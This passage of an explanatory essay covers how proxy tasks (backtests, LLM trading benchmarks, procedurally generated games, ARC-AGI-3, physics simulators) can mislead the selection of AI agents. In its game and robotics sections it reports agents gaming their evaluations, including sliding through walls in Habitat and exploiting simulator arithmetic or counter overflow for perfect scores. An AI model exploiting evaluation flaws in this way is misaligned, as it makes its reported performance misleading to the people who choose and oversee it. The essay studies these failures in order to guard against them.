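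*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects for the number of strategies tried. It compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the best ratio expected from the same number of worthless strategies, instead of with zero. A strategy with a ratio of 1.5 over five years is 3.4 standard errors above zero if the researcher tried no others. If it was the best of 45, the threshold is 1.0 and the lead is only 1.1 standard errors. If it was the best of 1,000, the threshold is 1.46 and the lead is about 0.1 standard errors.

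The full formula also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. According to CAIA, an association of investment professionals, it requires the number of *independent* trials. Developers running an evolutionary search would have to estimate that number, which can be far below the number of candidates, as the monthly rules show. The correction mainly helps developers judge how far to trust the winner. It can't improve the choice when every candidate has had the same number of rivals and the same length of record.

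A strategy selected on luck alone should earn nothing on average, before trading costs. Bailey and colleagues show that it can lose money if profits tend to reverse, as they might when other traders crowd into a method that has been doing well. The candidates with the best backtests then go on to do worst. Their warning that a good backtest predicts losses depends on such reversals, and in their simulations without them, later results were unrelated to the backtest.

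*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later results for a large group of real trading algorithms. An algorithm's Sharpe ratio in the backtest barely predicted its later performance, and results fell further short of the backtest for strategies that their designers had backtested more. Measures of risk, such as volatility (how much returns vary), were better predictors. One reason may be that a year of daily returns determines a strategy's volatility to within about 5 percent, but its Sharpe ratio only to within a full point.

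### When the market changes

A firm could have a long record, count its trials honestly and still choose badly, because what was profitable in the past may not be profitable next year. This can change quickly. In a second study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), Wang measured the profit from buying large US stocks just before each company announced its earnings and selling at the end of the day on which the market reacted. After costs and relative to the S&P 500 index, this rule earned 71 basis points per announcement in 2020, 4 in 2022 and −33 in 2026. The 2020 result was statistically significant by the usual test, so a search using only that year's data could reasonably have kept the rule.

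Early studies of language models as traders rarely tested for this. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that one well-known system, FinMem, had been tested on five stocks for six months, and another, TradingAgents, on three stocks for three months. FinMem's developers had reported a 62 percent gain on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li, Kim and colleagues ran it over the same dates, it gained 20 percent using GPT-4o-mini and 5 percent using the larger GPT-4o. Both results were still much better than holding Tesla shares, which lost 20 percent.

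The advantage faded when the tests covered two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that had since left the market. Leaving those companies out causes *survivorship bias*, since a list of today's successful companies makes almost any past strategy look good. The agents were too cautious when prices rose and took heavy losses when prices fell. They did poorly even though their models' training data probably covered most of those years, which should have helped.

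### Knowledge from the future

A backtest measures nothing useful if the agent can see what happens next, and small timing errors are enough to cause this. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a strategy can trade at the 16:00 closing price on a headline from 16:05. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for a day when a headline reports good results and bets against it when the results are bad. On 2026 data matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. When the replay showed each headline at its actual time and filled orders at the next market opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

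Even with correct timing, a language model can still remember from its training how stocks moved. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the true ranking was 0.69, but only 0.25 for periods after its *training cutoff*, the date its training data end.

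This memory can raise an agent's profit in a backtest. In the earnings study, Wang ran each agent once with the company's name and dates and once with both hidden. On announcements before its cutoff, an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 32.6 basis points per announcement when given the name and dates, and 1.4 when they were hidden. On announcements after the cutoff, it lost 25.5 basis points per announcement when given the name and dates.

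Part of that fall reflects the market, since buying before earnings was no longer profitable by 2026. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence, because both used the same announcements. Knowing the name raised returns by about 30 basis points before the cutoff and lowered them by 22 after it, although the second figure could be due to chance. For the three other models Wang tested this way, names changed returns by at most 7 basis points in either period, so a leak doesn't always show up in the returns.

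The safest test uses only data from after the model's cutoff, so the tester has to know the cutoff date. *LiveOption* (2026) tested eight language models on market data from 2025. One model's cutoff fell after that year, another's fell during it, and four developers reported no cutoff. Newer models have later cutoffs, which leave less unseen history to test on.

### How language-model traders have done

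Wang's first benchmark combines precise news times, trading costs, and runs with hidden names. Six language models each managed $100,000 in 56 large US stocks and made weekly decisions. The table gives average returns from the runs with hidden names. The 2026 period ended on November 11.

| Trader | 2026, rising market | 2022, falling market | 2020, crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
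| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |

In 2022 every model beat the S&P 500 fund, but the agents kept about half their money out of stocks, which limits losses in any falling market. A firm that selected on that year alone might have been impressed, yet the same caution cost the agents money in 2026. In 2020 they sold during the crash, going from 69 percent in stocks at the peak to 14 percent at the bottom, and were back to only 42 percent by the end of June.

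To separate skill from exposure, Wang estimated each run's *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what the agent would have earned from its exposure to the market and to small, fast-growing or recently successful companies. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but the standard error for one run was about 7 percentage points a year, so only a very large alpha would have been significant. The average over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1. Two runs of the same model in the same period differed by 5.2 points on average, so one run of each model would not have been enough to rank most of them reliably. Wang used small and mid-sized models, and stronger ones might do better.

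Results from live markets have been no better. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two groups of agents that their own company ran. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, and only 16 percent made a profit. Even a skilled trader would have struggled, because the platform charged 2.3 percent on every trade and periodically eliminated the weakest token.

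The second group is a fairer test. Its agents traded contracts linked to cryptocurrencies and other assets from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. By late July they had lost about $217,000 in total, and they would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August they made money on 41 percent of their completed trades, compared with 50 percent for human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may over-represent successful traders. But the pretend accounts left out the effect of the agents' own trades on prices, so the agents would probably have done worse in real trading.

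The agents also took the same risks in calm and volatile markets, with a typical position five times the money behind it. Forced closures, which happen when a position has lost nearly all its backing, ended only 3.2 percent of positions but accounted for 74 percent of gross losses. A backtest over calm months would have understated the losses from ignoring volatility.

### A search tested on later data

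Developers prompted these general-purpose language models to trade without selecting them by their trading results, so the losses don't show what a search over thousands of candidates would find. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, by Minchul Shin of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, ran a search on past economic data and then tested the winners on later data. The task was to forecast economic growth in the euro area by combining 23 professionals' forecasts, not to trade stocks.

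The search used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.6. The agent could edit one script, which turned the 23 forecasts into a single forecast. A separate program, which the agent could not change, ran the script on data from 1999 to 2016 and returned the typical size of its errors. At each date, the program gave the script only past data. As in Autoresearch, the agent kept only the edits that improved the score. Three independent searches tried 661 scripts. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 and scored the three winning scripts only after the searches had finished.

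The table gives each method's error relative to a simple average of the 23 forecasts, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Search data, 1999–2016 | Later data, 2017–2025 | Later data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 (232 scripts) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Search 2 (228 scripts) | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Search 3 (201 scripts) | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Best small group of forecasters, from an earlier study | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

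Two of the three discoveries still beat the simple average on the later data, and the one with the best search score also did best later, though its improvement shrank from 49 percent to 19 percent. The third search's winner did not beat the average, even though it had scored better than the first's during the search. With only 36 quarters of later data, none of the improvements is statistically clear. The third result also depends on the version of the data, because the same method beat the simple average by 4 percent on a newly assembled version. Opus 4.6 may also have read about growth after 2016, so it may have known what happened even though the later data was hidden from it.

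Most of the second search's success came from correcting each new forecast for the error in the most recent one. Without this correction, the improvement on later data fell from 19 percent to 1 percent. Professional forecasters can stay too optimistic for several quarters, and a script that corrects for this doesn't change their forecasts. A similarly predictable error in a share price would be harder to exploit for long, because traders who noticed it would buy or sell until it disappeared.

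## Video games as proxy tasks

A program can generate new levels of a video game for as long as a search needs them, whereas nobody can produce another twenty years of stock prices. Games also give exact scores, restart instantly and run much faster than people can play. The usual training run on one Atari game lasts 200 million frames, or about 38 days of ordinary play, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017). Machado and colleagues also like Atari games because outsiders designed them, so researchers can't have shaped the tasks to suit their own methods.

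Even so, most early Atari results provided little evidence about the third premise. Researchers typically trained an agent on one game, such as Breakout, and then reported how well it played that same game. The test bed's creators had used five games to choose their method's settings and tested it on the others. Later researchers did this inconsistently, and some tuned their methods separately for each game. Even the creators' procedure tests a training method rather than an agent, because a new agent is trained on each test game.

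### Memorised action sequences

An Atari game always starts in the same state, and the same button presses always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of presses. Machado and colleagues showed this with a program they called the Brute. It stores the sequences it has tried and their scores, replays the best one, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. It can't recognise that two situations are alike, so it learns nothing it could use in a new one. Yet in an earlier evaluation it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

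Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At each step, the game has a 25 percent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for this, but a memorised sequence soon gets out of step with the game. If a sequence changes buttons 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score in Space Invaders dropped from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's went from 673 to 687. Choosing the higher scorer without sticky actions would have meant choosing the Brute.

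Delaying the start of the game by a random number of steps works less well. After the delay the game is still deterministic, and programs like the Brute still do well.

### New levels of the same game

Sticky actions expose a memorised sequence, but the agent still sees the same few levels. Researchers at OpenAI therefore began to generate levels with a program, so that they could train an agent on some and test it on others. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) did this with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The table shows the percentage of levels completed after 256 million steps of training by agents with a small neural network and agents with a deeper one.

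| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks mastered the levels they were trained on but failed a third of the new ones. With 500, their scores differed by about one point on the training levels and almost ten points on new ones, so training scores alone would have given little reason to choose the better network. The deeper network also did slightly better on new levels after training on 2,000 levels than the small one did after training on an unlimited supply.

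These numbers are large, but far smaller than the 1.1 million tasks that the simple counting bound required for a tiny network and a gap of 0.1. The deeper network here is much bigger and had a gap of 0.07 with 2,000 levels.

The number of levels needed also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues tried random mazes in which the agent sees only nearby cells and has to remember where it has been. With 16,000 mazes the gap was still about 12 points, and it closed only at around 128,000. Developers have no formula for predicting this number, so they have to measure the gap on held-out levels. Some changes to training reduce the gap without adding levels. In CoinRun, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more than standard remedies for overfitting, such as switching off parts of the network at random.

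The follow-up was Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to score as well on new levels as on the training levels. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* reports that agents start to cope with new levels after training on 500 to 1,000. In many of the games, beyond a certain number of levels, adding more also raised scores on the training levels, probably because a large set includes easy levels that teach skills useful on harder ones.

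One Procgen experiment imitated Atari by giving agents the levels in a fixed order and ending the episode at the first failure. The agents became good at the first several levels, which looked like progress. When Cobbe and colleagues then chose the levels at random, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. The same may be true of many Atari agents from those years.

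Procgen supports the third premise in the easy case, where the proxies and the target come from the same generator. But a game's new levels have the same rules and kind of goal as its old ones. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end, so even a perfect score on new levels doesn't show whether an agent is looking for the coin or just running right. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition that added four held-out games to Procgen's 16. Contestants submitted training methods, so the competition, like the later tests of DiscoRL, tested how well a method learns a new game, not whether a trained agent can play one.

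### New worlds and goals

In 2021 DeepMind built a 3D environment, XLand, that generates goals as well as levels. As Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe it, each task has three parts:

- A world. The program arranges tiles into a landscape of floors and slopes, then adds players and movable objects: cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours.
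- A goal for each player. The program combines simple conditions such as "hold a purple sphere" and "be near a yellow sphere" with "and" and "or". Hide and seek needs only one condition per player: the seeker's is to see the opponent, and the hider's is the reverse.
- The other players, if there are any, who are themselves trained agents and may be rivals or partners.

A game lasts 900 steps, about two minutes at normal speed, and the agent earns a point for every step on which its goal is met. It can see its goal but not its reward, so it has to recognise when it has succeeded.

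Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything, so the system tested each one before using it. The agent and a control player that moved at random or did nothing each played the task ten times. The system used the task only if the control player did badly and the agent clearly beat it but did not already do too well.

XLand is one of the closest real examples of Ofer's proposal, because it combined gradient training with evolutionary selection. Periodically, the system compared two agents and replaced the worse one with a copy of the better, slightly changing the cut-offs used to choose the copy's tasks. The fitness metric used percentiles of normalised scores, so an agent that scored something on nearly every task ranked above one with a high average and many failures. Without this selection, the agents did worse on their weakest tasks, though not dramatically.

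Stooke and colleagues set aside some worlds and games for testing, and never trained an agent on a task that included any of them. The final agent earned some reward on every generated test task that a person could solve. This standard is easy to meet, since an agent could do so by achieving the goal for one step out of 900. The agent also played versions of capture the flag and hide and seek that it had not seen in training. But it failed some hand-designed tasks, including one that required using objects to climb to a higher floor. The generator had excluded worlds that could be solved only by building a ramp, so this task was outside the range of tasks used in training.

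After 100 million more training steps on a new task, which took about half an hour of computing, the agent often improved dramatically, while an agent that started from scratch often failed completely. Training on the proxies had therefore prepared the agent well to learn new tasks. But if the target task can't be sped up, 100 million steps at XLand's normal speed would take about five months.

### New rules

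AdA, DeepMind's policy with memory, needs much less practice because it adapts without changing its parameters. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues trained it in a version of XLand extended with "production rules" for what happens when objects meet (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. In some tasks, the agent can't see the rule and has to find it by experiment. The extended XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

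AdA gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The task resets after every trial, but AdA's memory carries over, as in RL². Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of choosing training tasks. One compared AdA with a player that did nothing, much as in the original XLand. The other kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, an idea similar to GROOVE's. Both worked far better than choosing tasks at random, and the archive worked best, especially when AdA had many trials.

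The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, each with a combination of goal and production rules that did not occur in training. AdA scored above 0.8 on 40 percent of them at the first trial and on 72 percent by the 13th, although it had never had more than six trials at a task in training. (A score of 1 is the reward that AdA earned after further training on the test tasks, so it doesn't mean perfect play.) The improvement was largest on harder tasks, with the 20th-percentile score rising from 0.04 to 0.61. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players.

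Learning to adapt did not make AdA worse on its first trial, where it did at least as well as an otherwise identical agent trained to do its best in a single trial. A firm that doesn't know how far its target will differ from the proxies therefore has good reason to select an agent that can adapt.

Bauer and colleagues also varied the size of the model and the range of tasks:

- Larger models did better, particularly on the hardest tasks and when they had more trials. However, their model with 265 million parameters in its main network did worse than one with 23 million unless it began by imitating a smaller trained agent.
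- A larger pool of training tasks raised test scores for models of the same size. The larger of two models gained more, which suggests that big models overfit more easily when tasks are few.
- Making the model larger brought less benefit when all the tasks were simple, for instance when all the worlds were flat.

These comparisons used one training run per setting, because results had varied little between runs.

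The task resets between AdA's trials, which a live market or a cooling plant would not do, so running 13 trials on a real system could be impractical even though they take less than nine minutes. Some of AdA's tasks do include irreversible mistakes, such as combining the wrong objects and destroying the ones it needs. In the tests, AdA often used early trials to find these dead ends and avoided them later. An agent that gets only one trial at its target task might have no chance to use what it learns from a dead end.

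### More tasks or more kinds of environment

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong et al., 2026) argues that agents need to practise under different rules, and that adding tasks under the same rules is not enough. The paper defines an *environment* by its rules, which determine what actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A *task* is a goal within an environment, with starting conditions, any constraints and a test of success. By these definitions, a new CoinRun level is a new task, while a new production rule in XLand creates a new environment.

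Let *U*(*E*) be an agent's average reward over the tasks in environment *E*, after it has had some time to adapt. More tasks in one environment *E*₀ help developers raise *U*(*E*₀). An agent that will face unfamiliar rules needs a high average of *U*(*E*) over many environments, and raising *U*(*E*₀) needn't raise that average. This argument doesn't show how large the difference is in practice, and Zhang and colleagues don't measure it by training some agents in one environment and others in many on the same budget. AdA's results don't show it either, because its larger task pools contained more goals as well as more rules.

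They accept that more tasks may be enough if an agent will always work under the same rules. For a firm with one target, they suggest generating variations of that target's environment. A trading firm might vary the fees, the delay before an order goes through, and how strongly prices respond to large orders. Rewriting the simulator's code adds nothing unless it changes what the agent sees or can do.

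A common objection to training agents in generated worlds, also raised against XLand, is that realistic worlds are extremely expensive to build. Even for self-driving cars, a relatively narrow problem, large teams needed years to make simulators good enough for training. Agents also tend to exploit errors in physics engines. Zhang and colleagues respond to a related worry, that agents may overfit to the quirks of artificial worlds. They recommend combining hand-written programs, whose rules developers can check, with learned models such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generate interactive worlds from a description. This might make varied worlds much cheaper to build, but agents could still exploit a learned world's errors, which are harder to find than bugs in a program.

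### ARC-AGI-3

Developers now test game-playing agents on whole games kept out of training. Zhang and colleagues give SIMA 2 and NitroGen as recent examples. The most closely watched such test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Each game is a series of puzzles on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games that only the organisers use for testing, and 55 private games for a competition.

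The score on each level depends on how many actions the agent uses compared with the median for people who completed that level. An agent that matches or beats the median gets full credit, while one that uses twice as many actions gets a quarter. Later levels count for more. People can solve all of the games, but few would score 100 percent. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

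The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI models scored below 1 percent in March. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 percent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

All these scores come from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI found that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. A firm comparing agents should therefore test each one in the setup it will use for the target task, since a low score may reflect the setup rather than the model.

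The semi-private games are good evidence that the latest models can handle new games of this kind, because a memorised sequence of actions is useless in a game the model has never seen. If the 55 games were a random sample, the bound for a single agent would limit the error to about 0.17, so Astra should average at least 0.83 on further games from the same designers. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own, and that in the more generous setup it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of levels. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient for longer.

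There is less evidence on the fully private games. Entries in that competition must run without internet access, on one graphics processor and for at most nine hours, which rules out the leading commercial models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 for a system that met those conditions. Commercial models tested on the semi-private games run on their developers' servers, so the developers could in principle see the games during a test.

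The scores are much weaker evidence of how far skills transfer, because the companies don't disclose what their models trained on. Training on programming, mathematics and other work may have made the models better at figuring out unfamiliar systems in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Alternatively, developers may have trained their models on thousands of games resembling the 25 public ones, which would make the result a larger version of Procgen. Either would be a success for proxy tasks, but the second would help only a firm that can generate close imitations of its target. ARC-AGI-3's games are much easier to imitate than a market because, as ARC Prize notes, they are deterministic and have fixed goals.

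Scores on the foundation's previous test, ARC-AGI-2, show that skill at one kind of puzzle doesn't automatically carry over to another. Its puzzles also use coloured grids, but they are still pictures with nothing to explore. In ARC Prize's *Results*, every model that has scores on both tests and got above 93 percent on ARC-AGI-2 also got above 96 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while those below 80 percent on the first got about 10 percent or less on the second. Between those levels there is no clear pattern:

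| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |

Different setups may explain some of the spread, but they are unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference between the first two models. As a proxy for ARC-AGI-3, the older test separates weak models from the very best but can't rank close competitors. A firm using it in July to choose between GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 would have picked GPT-5.6, which scored about a quarter as much as Opus 5 on the new games.

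## Simulated robots as proxy tasks

An Atari game on a developer's computer has the same rules and bugs that any player would meet. A simulated robot only approximates a real one, so the second and third premises are harder to satisfy. Developers simulate robots anyway because real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials on a real robot. At that rate, the 1.6 million runs of a modest evolutionary search would take one person about 32 years of full-time work.

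### What a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator divides time into short steps. In the simplest scheme, Euler's method, it updates the position *x* and velocity *v* of each part of the robot from the force *F* on that part and its mass *m*:

*x* ← *x* + *v*Δ*t*, *v* ← *v* + (*F*/*m*)Δ*t*,

where Δ*t* is the length of a step. The forces come from gravity, the motors and contact with other objects. The program then works out what the robot's cameras and other sensors would register, gives this to the policy, and receives the next motor commands. It departs from reality in several places:

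- Contact. A simple program checks for collisions only once per step. A foot moving down at 2 metres per second covers 2 cm in a step of 0.01 seconds, so it can be almost 2 cm below the floor before the program pushes it back.
- Friction. The program usually gives each surface a fixed coefficient, while real friction changes with dust, moisture and wear.
- Delay. A simulated motor can respond at once, but a real one responds late. If an arm is moving at 1 metre per second, a delay of 0.05 seconds puts it 5 cm from where the policy expects it to be.
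- Sensor noise. A simulated robot can know exactly where it is. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that a real robot's wheel and motion sensors misjudged its position by about 40 cm indoors, and that a laser scanner reduced the error to about 7 cm.

Developers can reduce some of these errors by measuring the real robot. In *RLinf-Co*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded a series of commands to a robot arm and replayed them in a simulator. They adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm moved in nearly the same way as the real one. The simulated gripper still strayed up to about 2 cm from the real path.

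### Getting the order right

Selection uses only the order of the candidates, so a simulator doesn't have to predict their exact scores. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90 percent of simulated trials and 40 percent of real ones, while policy B succeeds in 80 percent of simulated trials and 70 percent of real ones. A firm that selects by simulated results would choose A, whose real success rate is 30 points lower than B's. A simulator that gave A 10 percent and B 40 percent would have the same average error, 30 points, but the firm would correctly choose B.

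Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, use a measure that shows how costly such mistakes are. If *R*ᵢ is the real success rate of policy *i*, the *mean maximum rank violation* of *n* policies is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|,

where *j* ranges over the policies that the simulator wrongly places above or below *i*. For A and B it is 0.30. If their real success rates were 70 and 69 percent, swapping them would give only 0.01. The measure counts mistakes at the bottom of the ranking as heavily as mistakes at the top, though, and a firm that will use only the winner cares about the top.

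Kadian and colleagues tested whether agents rank the same in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, as they do in a real room. They scanned a room containing cardboard obstacles, built a copy of it in Habitat, and had nine trained agents navigate to set points in both. The 405 real trials took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

The researchers first used essentially the same settings as a 2019 public competition. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates on the real robot varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the real scores rose in an exact straight line with the simulated ones.) On a second measure, which also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, but the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

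Much of the problem came from collisions. An agent that hit a wall in Habitat slid along it, while the real robot stopped on contact. Some agents had learned to push against walls and slide around corners. Habitat measured each slide as a straight line, even where that line passed through a wall, so these agents could score better than an agent that took the shortest possible route.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Agreement was best with no sliding and no random error, which suggests that their model of the movement errors was inaccurate. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path measure, and the number of misordered pairs fell to five. These figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat, because the team chose the settings using the same nine agents.

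Overall agreement can also be a poor guide to whether a search will find the best agent. On the path measure, the agent that was best on the real robot came first in simulation under both the old and the new settings. Under the old settings it scored 0.81, just ahead of two agents with 0.80, so a firm relying on those scores would have been lucky to choose it. On the real robot it scored 0.74, while the other two scored 0.58 and 0.61. Under the new settings, which corrected the simulator, it led by 0.70 to 0.64.

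### Energy from nowhere

Agents can also exploit errors in the simulator's arithmetic. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of unexpected results from researchers who evolve programs and robots. Several of the stories involve faulty physics.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and selected them for swimming speed. Some moved impossibly fast by twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which can add energy through numerical error. For example, each step multiplies the energy of a weight on a spring by 1 + (ωΔ*t*)², where ω is how fast the weight oscillates and Δ*t* is the length of the time step. If ωΔ*t* is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01 percent per step. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, its energy grows by 1 percent per step and doubles in 70 steps. A creature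 can therefore gain energy from these errors by twitching quickly.

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the ground during these long steps. The force that pushed the cells back out made the robots vibrate quickly across the floor.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost immediately, some of the worst candidates got nearly perfect scores in the simulator. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or pilot.

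These exploits were easy to notice because the results were absurd. A robot that relies on simulated friction being slightly too high would look normal until it dropped something. Selecting on real hardware doesn't fully solve the problem. Lehman and colleagues describe how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to distinguish two electrical signals. It worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. A search can exploit anything that stays the same across its trials, which is a reason to vary them.

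### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different random settings. Let ξ be a list of settings, such as an object's mass, its friction, the motor delay, the camera's position and the colours of the room. Developers choose a distribution *P* of settings and look for the policy parameters θ that maximise

E[*J*(π_θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from *P*,

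where *J* is the total reward the policy collects under those settings. Each draw is a new proxy task, and the developers hope that reality will resemble one more draw. A policy that works only at one level of friction fails in most versions and gets a low average.

A policy that is robust to varied conditions can be too cautious in some of them. Suppose a two-fingered gripper has to lift a fruit that weighs 2 newtons, and the coefficient of friction μ can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Each finger must press with at least 2/(2μ) newtons, which is 5 newtons for the most slippery fruit and 1.25 for the least. A policy that can't tell them apart has to press with 5 newtons every time to avoid dropping any, and may crush a ripe fruit that needed a quarter of that. A policy with memory can start gently and press harder if the fruit slips. Shi and colleagues note that randomisation often takes extensive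 training and careful manual tuning to avoid overly cautious policies.

The method also protects only against simulator errors that the developers think to vary. If agents can slide along walls in every version of the simulator, they will still learn to do so.

The idea dates from the 1990s. Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulation, and found in 1995 that the controllers worked best on the real robot when the simulator had about as much noise as reality. Controllers evolved with no noise, or with twice as much as in reality, did worse. Jakobi then developed "minimal simulations", which model only the few features a task depends on and vary everything else randomly from trial to trial. In one of them, he evolved a controller that drove a real robot down a corridor and turned it at the junction toward the side from which a light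 had shone earlier.

In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to images. They trained a neural network on simulated scenes with random colours and textures, and it then located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 cm.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a harder test, in which OpenAI's robot hand had to turn a block in its palm to one requested position after another. Each trial counted how many positions the hand reached, up to 50, before it dropped the block or ran out of time. The policy trained with full randomisation had a median of 50 in simulation and 13 over ten trials on the real hand. On the real hand, a policy trained without any randomisation had a median of 0, and one trained with everything except the physics randomised had a median of 2. Training with full randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience,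 while a policy trained without it did equally well in its own simulator after about 3 years. The two policies' training scores therefore didn't show which would work on the real hand.

In 2019, OpenAI trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. This time a program widened the range of each setting whenever the policy performed well at the edge of the current range. The hand succeeded 60 percent of the time on scrambles that needed 15 turns of the cube's faces, and 20 percent of the time on the hardest scrambles, which need 26. A standard algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to turn them without dropping the cube.

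More random variation doesn't always help. Kadian and colleagues trained some agents with random errors in their movements. For each of three kinds of visual input, the agent trained with larger errors did better on the real robot than the one trained with errors half as large. But among the agents that used only a colour camera, the best was one trained with no errors, even though it had trained with sliding turned on. There was only one agent of each kind, so chance may explain some of these differences.

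### Training on simulated and real data together

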